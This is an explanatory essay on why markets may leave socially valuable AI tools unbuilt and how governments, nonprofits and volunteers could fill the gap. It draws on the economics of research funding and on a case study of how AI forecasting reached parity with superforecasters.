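# Public and nonprofit provision of AI tools that markets may not supply

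## Which AI tools are at issue, and who could supply them?

An AI tool is a product or service that uses one or more AI models to do a particular job, such as checking the claims in a news article or screening orders for synthetic DNA for sequences from dangerous viruses. Companies build most AI tools because people will pay for them. Some tools might do the public a great deal of good but earn little, so it is less clear who will build them. The worry is that this leaves market gaps, which are tools worth more to society than they cost that companies would not build, or would build too late, in a worse form, or only for some of the people who need them. Governments, charities, universities and volunteers could fill these gaps by building the tools or paying someone else to.

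### Models and tools

Almost every AI tool of this kind is built on a general model, which can write, program, summarise and reason across many subjects. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote. Companies spend the money because there are customers for these models. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), a comparison done for the research firm SemiAnalysis in late November, covered new models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Chinese developers.

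Anyone can pay to use an AI model that someone else has built. Anthropic charges $8 for each million tokens (fragments of words) sent to its model Claude Fable 5.2 and $40 for each million the model returns (Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). Kan and colleagues point out that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. Still, a charity with a modest budget can use a model that it could never have afforded to make.

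Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, called Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do on a computer. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including those two, on the ordinary work of the research institute Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

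Most people cannot use an AI model on its own. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Under the European Union's AI Act, too, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an "AI system". However, Sun, Parker and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) and found no clear, consistent definitions. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus additional components, including an interface.

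The parts added around a model can matter a good deal. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which a Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, over obscene material. The court faulted their system rather than the underlying model because the components around the model had elicited the obscene output. Useful behaviour also depends on the added parts. A general model may be able to check a fact or compare two treaty drafts, but somebody still has to turn that ability into a service that works every day for people who did not build it.

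### What a tool needs

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt go through most of the necessary inputs in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. For a tool that checks facts, the inputs would look something like this:

| Input | What it contributes | In a fact-checking tool |
|---|---|---|
| General model | The basic ability to read, write and reason | A model rented from an AI company |
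| Data | Examples of the job, done well and badly | Claims that human checkers have already judged, with their evidence |
| A way to score results | Evidence that one version beats another | A few thousand claims with agreed verdicts |
| Scaffold | Instructions, tools and an order of work | Software that splits an article into claims, runs searches and asks the model for a verdict on each |
| Computing power | Room to run the model often, and for longer on each task | Enough to keep up with a day's news |
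| Interface | A place where people meet the result | A short note under the article |
| Users who trust it | An effect on what people believe or do | Readers of different politics who accept the verdicts |

Researchers usually score results with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets them compare AI systems. A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools and a sequence of steps. In the launch announcement for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the makers of Devin, a software-engineering assistant, said they were putting the new model into Devin's harness that same day. The model and the harness came from different companies, and Devin's makers could swap in a better model without starting again.

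Benchmarks also steer development. Forethought argues that a score gives developers a target and allows fast, automated learning, as when the Go program AlphaGo improved by playing against itself. So it matters who writes the benchmarks and why. Kan and colleagues built theirs from 206 tasks in the fields where they expect the strongest models to have the most impact, including chip design, finance and quantitative trading. They deliberately left out government. Their list does include alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, so the same task is sometimes useful for both business and safety. But someone choosing tasks this way would be unlikely to start with treaty monitoring.

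Benchmark scores can also overstate how useful a model is. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons: designers often calibrate benchmarks against earlier models instead of people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models to the test. Epoch instead took tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the models by the standards it applies to human work. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. This grading takes more effort than an ordinary benchmark, so using it for a public-interest tool requires funding.

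Data is a different problem, because a tool may need little of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models (trained them further for a purpose) with as few as 1,000 examples. Those examples came from a stronger model, however, so for a job that no model yet does well, the examples have to come from people. Forethought suggests collecting records of identified mistakes for tools that help people avoid bad decisions, and researchers' working notes and conversations for tools that automate research.

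The last two rows of the table have little to do with AI. Forethought expects that for some applications the main obstacle will be an awkward interface, a poor reputation, an institution that is not ready to adopt the tool, or the lack of a companion technology, such as a privacy system that cautious users would insist on. Funding better data would not remove these obstacles.

### Epistemic, coordination and risk-targeted tools

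Forethought sorts the tools it considers most promising into three groups. One group, epistemic tools, helps people find out what is true or likely. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) proposes "community notes for everything", in which AI would add context wherever people read. A similar feature on the social network X shows corrections under some misleading posts once enough readers with differing views have rated the corrections helpful. Epistemic tools also include forecasting systems and, more speculatively, tools for working through moral questions.

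Coordination tools help parties reach, check and keep agreements. Suppose two governments would both like to limit some weapon, but neither trusts the other to comply, and neither will let the other's inspectors into its secret facilities. Forethought imagines AI arms inspectors that both sides could trust not to leak what they see. Such a system might examine the evidence and report only whether each side had kept the agreement. Trust would be the hardest of the seven inputs to supply here, because each government would need confidence in software that the other might have tampered with.

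Risk-targeted tools each address one specific danger. One such tool would screen orders for synthetic DNA before laboratories fill them and stop those that could help someone make a pandemic virus. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that a person could design a genetic sequence, send it to a laboratory for synthesis and have the product within five days. This group also includes automated research into AI safety and tools that protect AI companies' models from theft.

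Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt choose these tools to lower existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or some other permanent catastrophe. They regard rapid AI progress as the greatest source of that risk today. They say a society facing it has to see which challenges are coming and what might help, then coordinate on a strategy, and then carry it out. Each group of tools serves one of these steps. They also argue that even a few months' head start could put a protective capability in place before the danger it is meant to counter. The ranking is a judgement, and Forethought says "we guess" when it places the highest priorities in these groups.

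People who share the aim disagree about how much effort it warrants. Forethought proposes in an essay that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk focus on this now. The careers charity 80,000 Hours draws heavily on that essay in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, but it calls the field immature and suggests starting with something like a few hundred people.

People with other aims would list different tools. A health ministry might put diagnosis in rural clinics first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI systems perform worse in languages that are rare in their training data, so an organisation concerned with access might fund speech tools in those languages. 80,000 Hours agrees that health and education tools could be useful, but ranks them lower because the market already rewards them more and they seem less able to prevent a global catastrophe.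 The first reason matters to anyone deciding where public money would make a difference, but the second will persuade only people who put preventing catastrophe first. Markets may fail to supply a tool for a small language community whether or not it affects human survival.

### Where the idea comes from

The thinking behind the list predates today's AI. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people can affect how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. He proposed differential technological development (many later writers say "technology"), which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the rest, so that vaccines and sensors come before new biological weapons.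 Sorting technologies this way is difficult. Bostrom thought superintelligence worth promoting because it could help against other threats, while Buterin treats superintelligent AI as a main reason for caution. Buterin calls his own version "d/acc", where "acc" is short for acceleration and the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. He traces its core to differential technology development and adds that the defences should not depend on a small group staying in control. He also connects the idea to market gaps, holding that "maximize profit" will not find the right directions unaided. A year later, in *d/acc* (2025), he addressed the objection that strong AI may arrive too soon for defensive technology alone to be enough, and discussed legal liability and an emergency means of cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. In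 *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) apply only the accelerating half of Bostrom's idea to uses of AI, because anyone can start building a helpful tool, whereas slowing a harmful one usually takes broad agreement and makes opponents.

### Who could supply them

Companies are the obvious suppliers, either large AI developers or smaller firms that rent a model and build the rest of the tool. Governments can tax, legislate and buy, and they hold records that nobody else has. Nonprofits can choose a project for its benefit rather than its revenue, if donors agree. Academic groups know their subjects and have long produced datasets and benchmarks. Volunteers can give a tool something that is hard to buy. For example, X owns the software behind its community notes, but unpaid users write and rate the notes, and Buterin praises the system because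 it favours notes that people across the political spectrum approve of.

A single organisation rarely has to supply every part of an AI tool. For a fact-checking tool, a company could provide the model, a university the benchmark, a charity the interface and a government the funding.

Paying for a tool and building it are therefore separate choices. Balvi, a fund that grew out of an accidental cryptocurrency windfall in 2021, pays other groups to work against airborne disease, including on cheap air-quality testing, vaccines and the early detection of epidemics. According to Buterin, it requires everything it funds to be open source, so that others can use and change the results. A funder like this needs to know what to ask for and how to tell whether it got it, while a builder needs engineers and someone to keep the tool running after launch.

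When a tool lacks good data, Forethought suggests that a funder might achieve more by offering a prize for better benchmarks than by collecting the data directly. In other cases, it suggests that the funder build a working early version, because a tool that people can try may attract investment from others.

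## Why would a market leave a valuable AI tool unbuilt?

A company deciding whether to build an AI tool weighs what the tool would cost against what customers would pay. Benefits to anyone else, however large, earn the company nothing. Economists have studied this problem since the 1950s, mostly for scientific research and medicines, and much of their reasoning also applies to AI tools.

### The break-even share

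The key quantity is the captured share, the fraction of a tool's total benefit that its builder can turn into revenue. In an invented example, a tool that finds flaws in widely used free software costs $20 million to build and is worth $200 million to society. A company profits only if its captured share exceeds 10%, because 10% of $200 million just covers the cost. At 5%, the company would bring in $10 million in revenue and lose $10 million overall, so it waits. If the cost of building halves every year, after one year the tool will cost $10 million to build and the company can break even.

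The rule is that a company builds when

captured share × benefit to society ≥ cost of building.

Society as a whole would want the tool whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Between those two conditions lie the market gaps.

If the tool would bring $20 million of benefit a year for the next ten years, waiting a year would lose $20 million of the $200 million total and save $10 million in building costs. Whether a funder should step in early therefore depends on the value of having the tool sooner.

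### Why builders capture so little

Some AI tools, or parts of them, are public goods, meaning that one person can use them without leaving less for others, and it is hard to keep out people who have not paid. Examples include a published benchmark and a fix to a free software library.

The economist Richard Nelson made the classic argument about research in "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959). A private laboratory spends on basic research until the last dollar brings in a dollar of revenue. Other people also benefit from the results, so that last dollar is worth more than a dollar to society. If companies do any basic research at all, that is therefore a reason to spend more on it. The argument is not conclusive, because research projects differ and the costs of public and private laboratories are hard to compare. Decades later, in "Reflections on 'The Simple Economics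 of Basic Research'", Nelson thought most of the paper had held up, including the point that basic research makes later inventions possible in ways nobody can predict. He thought one major point had not fully held up, because companies and universities can sometimes patent basic results, which has caused problems of its own.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated invention as the production of information and gave three reasons to expect markets to produce too little of it. Research is risky, and insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. The inventor can charge for only part of the benefit. Information costs the same to produce whether one firm or a thousand use it, so any price above the cost of passing it on keeps some users away.

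Arrow illustrates the second reason with a metal found to resist high heat. Under a perfect patent system, everyone who makes use of that property would pay the discoverer. So would a rival who was inspired to test related metals, and everyone who benefits from what the rival finds. No real patent law can collect all these payments. Selling the information privately is also difficult, because buyers can't tell what it is worth until they have it, and then they no longer need to pay.

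A fact-checking benchmark has all of these problems. Its makers cannot know in advance whether it will be useful. Once they publish it, competitors can learn from it for free, but if they keep it secret, fewer developers will use it to improve their tools.

Arrow also found a bias against the biggest inventions. To illustrate his reasoning with invented numbers, suppose that checking a contract costs $10 and a new tool lowers the cost to $8. The inventor can charge a $2 fee, so customers still pay $10 and the inventor keeps the whole gain. Now suppose the tool lowers the cost to $1, and the inventor earns the most by setting the price at $5. Customers save $5 on every contract, and the inventor gets none of that saving. An AI tool that makes a task ten times cheaper is more like the second case.

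Past estimates generally suggest that drug companies capture between 2% and 20% of the social value of their innovations, according to the review in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2013; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2015). The paper also cites an estimate that producers across the economy captured only a minuscule fraction of the gains from technological advances between 1948 and 2001. If AI tools resembled drugs, the $20 million tool would be profitable for some builders and not for others.

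### Returns that come too late

Budish, Roin and Williams studied whether companies neglect research that takes a long time to pay off. This is hard to test because nobody can observe a project that never started. They chose cancer drugs because regulators usually want evidence that a drug extends patients' lives, so trials take longer when patients survive longer.

Of two prostate cancer trials from 2011, a private company, Cougar Biotechnology, paid for the one that took 3 years, which studied patients whose cancer had spread. The government's National Cancer Institute paid for the other, which studied patients with early, localised cancer and took 18 years.

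A company usually patents a drug before the trials begin, and the patent lasts 20 years. A long trial therefore eats up most of the time in which the company can charge a high price. In the model that Budish and colleagues use, the company invests if its yearly profit times its years of monopoly covers the cost. Society would invest if the yearly social benefit times the drug's years of use covers the cost. Both counts of years allow for the chance of failure and give later years less weight. Dividing one side by the other gives the captured share:

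captured share = (yearly profit ÷ yearly social benefit) × (years of monopoly ÷ years of use).

To see how much the second factor matters, suppose each year counts for 5% less than the year before. Weighted this way, the company's monopoly covers about 58% of the drug's useful life after a 3-year trial and about 10% after an 18-year trial. Both figures fall further if companies are also more impatient than society.

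The data fit this pattern. Budish and colleagues matched cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patients' survival rates. Metastatic cancers, which have spread and have a five-year survival rate of about 10%, had nearly 12,000 trials. Localised cancers, with a survival rate of about 70%, had just over 6,000. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer, against more than 17,000 for cancers that had come back. A rough adjustment for the life-years lost to each cancer changed little.

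Other factors, such as a lack of good ideas for treating early cancers, could still explain this. So the researchers looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, where regulators often accept blood counts and similar measures in place of survival. Trials for these cancers can be short even when patients live for years, and the researchers found no link between longer survival and less research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, reports that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment than solid tumours, and that each year cut from the delay raised investment by 7–23%.

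That test shows that delay matters, but some response to delay is sensible because society also prefers quick results. The researchers therefore compared publicly and privately funded trials, and found that long delays discouraged both, but private ones significantly more. All six drugs that US regulators had approved for preventing cancer either relied on substitute measures or won approval through publicly funded trials.

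Budish and colleagues estimate that US patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the delays. *What inventions are we missing?* (Williams 2019) gives the loss as 1.07 years per patient. Valued at $100,000 per year of life, the total loss is $89 billion. The estimate depends on blood cancers and solid tumours being similar in the other ways that matter to drug companies. The study also cannot separate the effect of patents from the effect of impatience.

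A later article, *Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs*, presents its data as contradictory evidence. It finds that companies mainly sponsor trials for breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, and most of these have high survival rates even at stage III. But these cancers are also common and have many paying patients, so comparing cancers of different organs does not isolate the effect of delay.

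The cancer numbers don't apply directly to AI tools, which seldom need an 18-year trial and whose makers depend less on patents than drug companies do. The mechanism applies best to tools that take years to evaluate. Governments might want to test a treaty-monitoring system over several rounds of inspections before relying on it. By then a competitor could have copied it, or a better general model could have replaced it.

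### Buyers who are poor, few or not yet born

A tool can also lack a market because the people who need it cannot pay. Vaccines for diseases of poor countries are the standard example. *Making Practical Markets for Vaccines* describes a malaria vaccine candidate that the drug company GSK shelved for 15 years, until outside funding for the trials apparently got development moving. It also reports the economist Amy Finkelstein's finding that each extra $1 of expected yearly revenue from a vaccine leads companies to spend about 6 cents more a year on research. Companies do respond to demand, but a funder who relies on demand alone may need to promise a lot of it.

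Other tools have too few buyers. The AI arms inspector that Forethought imagines would have only a handful of governments as customers. Its builder would have to pay to develop it before any government had promised to buy it, and a lone customer could then push the price down.

A market may leave a valuable tool unbuilt if many of the people it would benefit are not yet born, because they cannot pay for it. Budish and colleagues quote an estimate that a permanent 1% fall in cancer deaths would be worth nearly $500 billion to current and future generations of Americans. A company that achieved this could charge only current generations, and only while its patent lasted. Future people would be most of the beneficiaries of tools that reduce the risk of human extinction.

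### Buyers who cannot judge quality

Sometimes people would pay for a product but cannot tell a good one from a bad one. In 1980 the legal scholar Henry Hansmann called this problem contract failure and based a theory of nonprofits on it. For example, someone who pays to feed strangers overseas cannot see whether the food arrives, and a profit-seeking supplier could keep part of the money. A nonprofit is not allowed to pay out its surplus to owners, so its managers gain less from cheating and customers have a reason to trust it.

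Many epistemic tools have this problem. A person who asks a fact-checker about a vaccine usually does so because they cannot work out the answer alone. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from a US security think tank, predicts that businesses and governments will be more cautious buyers of AI than consumers. It describes two problems in consumer markets: buyers know much less than sellers, and some of the risk falls on people outside the sale.

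Legal scholars dispute how far Hansmann's theory goes. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* argues that the theory works for donors, who pay for a service that somebody else receives, but confuses matters for nonprofits that serve their own customers. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and objects to comparing what a nonprofit manager and a company manager would each gain from cheating. These doubts seem reasonable for AI tools. A nonprofit fact-checker has no shareholders to enrich, but it may have donors with strong political views. Published tests of its accuracy might reassure users more than its nonprofit status.

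### Why governments leave some demand unmet

If markets supply too few public goods, voters can ask the government for more, but they will not all want the same amount. In *Toward a Theory of the Voluntary Non-Profit Sector in a Three-Sector Economy*, an early version of a paper published in 1975, Weisbrod (1972) imagines seven voters who pay equal taxes for a public service. Under majority rule, the government supplies the amount the middle voter wants. Three voters think this is too much, and three would pay for more.

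The three who want more can move away, form a smaller local government, buy something similar for themselves, or set up a nonprofit. Weisbrod expects that nonprofits will often provide a service before the government does, because at first only a minority wants it and the majority votes against providing it. In sixteenth-century England, private charities paid for schools, hospitals, bridges, firefighting equipment and harbour cleaning while the government provided few civilian services. Weisbrod considers this suggestive evidence.

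Protection against unlikely catastrophes fits Weisbrod's theory well. Most voters rarely think about it, but a small group of people cares about it a great deal and funds research through charities. However, nonprofits may supply too little as well, because anyone who benefits can leave the donating to others.

### Four claims that people confuse

"The market won't build it" can mean that companies will never build a tool, will build it late, will build a distorted version, or will build it only for people who pay. Evidence for one of these claims may be irrelevant to the others.

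A tool stays unbuilt when its developer could capture almost none of its value. Budish and colleagues give the example of an expensive trial to find out whether a certain pattern of exercise prevents heart disease. No profit-seeking company would run it, because anyone could use the answer. A public database of errors that AI systems make might go unbuilt for the same reason.

The claim that a market will build a tool late is weaker than the claim that it will never build it, and for AI it is often more plausible. In the invented example, the company with a 5% share does build the tool, but a year later than society would have liked. To show that a tool will be late, a funder has to estimate when companies would build it, which is harder than showing that nobody sells it today.

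Distortion is easy to miss because a product exists. Weisbrod points out that many public goods have private substitutes. A shipowner can buy radar instead of paying towards a lighthouse, and a household can buy locks and alarms instead of voting for more police. The substitute gives its owner more control but does less for everybody else. Similarly, a security company might sell a bank a service that protects only the bank's copy of a free software library, even though repairing the library itself would protect everyone who uses it.

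A company that sells a drug has little reason to find out whether patients could use less of it. The SONIA trial in breast cancer tested whether doctors could hold back an expensive class of drugs until the second round of treatment. According to *Independent cancer research in low- and middle-income countries*, patients who got the drugs later did as well on the trial's measure of disease progression, at a much lower cost.

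Charging for a tool keeps some people from using it. Arrow notes that the better an inventor does at turning information into property, the less people use it. A company might build an excellent forecasting system and sell it only to investment funds, while a health ministry goes without. The ideal price for Arrow's pure information is zero, but each use of an AI tool takes computing power that somebody has to pay for, so its ideal price is the running cost.

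### What cheaper software would change

AI that writes software makes tools cheaper to build, so some gaps will close without any help. The last column of the table shows which ones would close in the invented example, assuming that $12 million of the $20 million is spent on software, whose cost halves every year, and the other $8 million on things that do not get cheaper, such as collecting data, legal cover and winning users' trust.

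| Captured share | Revenue | Wait if the whole cost halves yearly | Wait if $8 million of the cost never falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $30 million | None | None |
| 5% | $10 million | 1 year | 2.6 years |
| 3% | $6 million | 1.7 years | Never built |
| 1% | $2 million | 3.3 years | Never built |
| 0% | $0 | Never built | Never built |

If the whole cost falls, even a company with a 1% share builds the tool within about three years, but if part of the cost doesn't fall, any company that expects less than $8 million in revenue never builds it. Lower costs also won't create a buyer where there is none, although they may let volunteers or a small charity build the tool.

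The obstacles that remain when code is cheap are often the ones that matter for public-interest tools. Two hostile governments still have to trust the same inspector, the law still keeps health records private, and a DNA-screening company could still owe just as much in damages after missing a dangerous order. AI may reduce some of these obstacles too, for instance by putting old records in order, but there is no reason to expect them to halve every year.

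When software becomes cheaper to build, it also becomes cheaper to copy. If competitors can reproduce a tool in a week, its builder may have to cut the price and so capture a smaller share of the tool's value. In the example, a company whose share halves every year along with its costs never breaks even.

### How the Institute for Progress applies the theory

*Preparing for Launch*, by Fist, Burga and Hwang, applies these ideas to AI in science and security. The essay introduces IFP's *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of project proposals. It argues that many benefits of AI "may not come quickly (or at all)" under existing commercial incentives because of two of Arrow's problems: public goods, and risky research with large upfront costs.

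Fist and colleagues give as examples AI that repeats scientific studies to check the results, research into treatments that nobody can patent, and basic neuroscience with no immediate commercial use. AI that repeats studies would help every scientist who relies on the literature, but few scientists would pay to have someone else's paper checked. They also quote the grantmaker Jacob Trefethen's list of achievable medical technologies, including vaccines for malaria and for tuberculosis in adults, which together would save about 3.6 million lives a year.

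AI companies have some reason to prevent misuse of their models, but a company would suffer only part of the harm from a pandemic or an attack on the power grid. The essay also argues that, in the worst case, the risks to the public could far exceed companies' incentives to prevent them.

Fist and colleagues advise funders against building a tool too soon when better AI is likely to make it much cheaper. When they wrote, formally verifying all the software in critical infrastructure (proving mathematically that it behaves as intended) looked extremely expensive, but they expected better AI to make it affordable. In such cases, they recommended tracking AI's abilities and fixing the slow government purchasing that would hold up deployment. They chose projects that companies are unlikely to carry out by default, that people could finish or fully set up by 2030, and that rapid AI progress makes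 more important.

The first criterion is the hardest to apply because it requires predicting what companies will do. The general theory shows only why they might do too little. For each project, someone still has to estimate the cost, the benefit and the share of the benefit that a company could capture.

### The case for leaving it to the market

A low captured share does not prove that there is a gap. If a tool is worth a thousand times its cost, its developer needs to capture only 0.1% of that value to break even. Fist and colleagues give a good example themselves. Google's work on language, which was meant to improve its search results and sell more advertising, produced the transformer, the design behind almost all leading AI models. Google published the design, and competitors such as OpenAI built businesses on it. Google surely captured a small part of the total value, yet it had enough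 reason to do the work.

Companies also supply public goods on purpose. A reputation for useful science attracts customers and goodwill from regulators, and researchers like to work where they can publish. Fist and colleagues list several scientific models from companies, including Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs' AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, and Microsoft's Aurora, which forecasts the weather and other conditions. Companies also want to protect themselves. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for security flaws, found one in the free database software SQLite that only attackers had known about. Companies that use free software in their own products benefit when its flaws are fixed, even if everyone else benefits too.

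These motives apply only to some kinds of work. Companies seeking a good reputation favour work that the public will notice, and companies protecting themselves favour software that they use. Neither motive gives a company reason to build a dull dataset for a small language community.

Governments fail too. Arrow concluded that government or some other body outside the profit system should finance research, but he also cited an argument that officials avoid risky projects and centralise too much. Fist and colleagues complain that lead researchers on US public grants spend almost half their time on grant paperwork, that funding can take up to 20 months to arrive, and that outdated government computer systems keep useful scientific data out of reach. Public money can also crowd out private spending.

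Some critics reject public funding of research altogether. Terence Kealey argued in a 1996 book that science would do better without it, though *A Science Funding Contrarian*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, calls his reading of history selective. The Cato Institute pointed out in a 2020 brief that war, not economic theory, first pushed the British and US governments into funding research. That is a fair point about the policy's origins, but it doesn't show whether the policy works. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) considered serious theoretical objections to public support, examined the evidence, and still supported a general presumption that markets alone invest too little in research.

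A presumption about research in general is weak evidence about any particular AI tool, especially one that somebody would pay for. Forecasting is a useful test case because investors will pay for accurate predictions that could also help the public.

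## Did the market build AI forecasting without help?

In 2024 the best AI forecasters were clearly less accurate than skilled people. By autumn 2026 they were about as accurate, and startups were selling forecasts for a few dollars each. Charitable funders had wanted to speed up this progress and had paid for some of the groundwork. It is hard to tell how much of the work companies would have done anyway.

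### What advocates proposed

This section is about judgmental forecasting, in which a forecaster gives a probability for an event, such as a ceasefire or an election upset, when there is too little data for a purely statistical prediction. Researchers call people with outstanding records at this "superforecasters".

In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden argued that AI's ability to understand the world should improve faster than its ability to build new technologies. Finnveden thought that most of the risk of human extinction comes from errors that well-informed people would avoid. The essay's list of projects included new forecasting benchmarks, partly so that AI companies and governments would know when AI had become good at forecasting.

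Another project was to have one model write questions about the next day's news, others forecast the answers, and another read the news and score the forecasts. This would give developers a nearly endless supply of training data. Finnveden's main worry was that the models of 2024 were not quite good enough to make this easy.

Finnveden also proposed training models only on old data. If a model were trained only on text written up to 1995, researchers could ask it about 2005, check its answers at once, and learn which methods work for predicting ten years ahead. Keeping later information out is difficult because websites update old articles. One academic team had dealt with this by allowing only a few websites with reliable dates, which cut its system off from most of the web.

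Coefficient Giving, a large US charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, later offered money for similar work. Its *Request for Proposals*, to which Finnveden contributed, set out plans for $8–10 million in grants, typically of $100,000 to $1 million each. The funder expected to support more forecasting projects than fact-checkers and other aids to reasoning. It wanted forecasts to be more accurate and more relevant to decisions affecting many people, so it asked for tools that explain the reasoning behind a forecast or break a vague question into measurable parts. Companies could apply, but they were held to a higher standard than nonprofits.

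The funder thought that leading general models might match superforecasters before 2030 even if nobody adapted them for forecasting, and it did not claim that accurate AI forecasting depended on its grants.

### How good the forecasters became

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Epoch AI points out that the benchmark's questions concern events that have not happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training data. Some questions come from databases of statistics on the economy, conflict and other topics. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and often call for judgement about one-off events. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best models.

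AI systems matched superforecasters in July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Chance could explain the differences between the superforecasters' scores and those of systems from the startup Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first model to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. But the superforecasters had last answered questions in 2024, so the institute used a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems. It warned that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

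The Metaculus Cup is a public contest in which people and AI systems forecast a new batch of topical questions each week. Metaculus, the platform that runs it, is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose (Metaculus, 2026). AI systems took first and second place in the contest that ended in September, and Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that no AI had won before. The result shows that an AI can beat a large and varied field, but the contest was not a controlled comparison. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with the startup Preseen, likened such tournament results to exhibition matches.

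Metaculus also runs a stricter test. In the spring 2026 round, which Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, describes, ten professional forecasters and a team of ten bots answered the same 99 questions. Metaculus picked the ten bots by their results on other questions and hid the professionals' forecasts from them. It scored each question by comparing the probabilities that the two teams had given to what actually happened:

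score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability).

The table gives the average scores from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column converts each score into probabilities for an event that happened and that the professionals had given a 70% chance.

| Round | Bots' average score | Bots' forecast if the professionals gave 70% |
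|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The bots made no clear progress until mid-2025 and then almost closed the gap with the professionals within a year. The summer difference is far too small to show that either team was better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

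### What the scores leave open

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the ForecastBench result. Its *Not So Fast* objects that in 2024 the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts. It also objects that many of the questions are unlike those the company's clients ask. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the dispute, but the Forecasting Research Institute concedes that the human baseline is old.

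A more serious objection is that the AI systems may be copying market prices. On market questions, ForecastBench gives each system the current market price, which is already a good forecast. Good Judgment notes that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026) reanalysed the results as of August and found that 442 entrants had done worse than the price and that no entrant, including the superforecasters, had demonstrably beaten it.

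So ForecastBench is weak evidence about how well AI forecasts when there is no market to consult. The Metaculus comparison is better, since the bots could not see the professionals' answers, although they could still look for prices on similar questions elsewhere. This matters for public uses because few of the questions a health ministry or a city government would ask have a market price.

### How the startups work and earn money

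FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic build scaffolds that take a general model through a long research process. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system used several AI agents to read websites and returned a probability of 7%, with 212 sources. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, though this agreement doesn't show that any of them is right. FutureSearch's forecast cost $8 and took five minutes, whereas Alexander reports that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

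Speed also makes a different kind of research practical, since an AI can do in half an hour what would take de Neufville a week. De Neufville describes Preseen's agent reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and following Vatican newsletters for another.

The startups can also make money without customers. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. FutureSearch says it is beating the stock market. Alexander believed the founders but said the stock-market gains could be luck. These profits are compatible with Dominus's finding, because a trader can choose to bet only when the price looks wrong, while a benchmark also counts the questions where the price was right.

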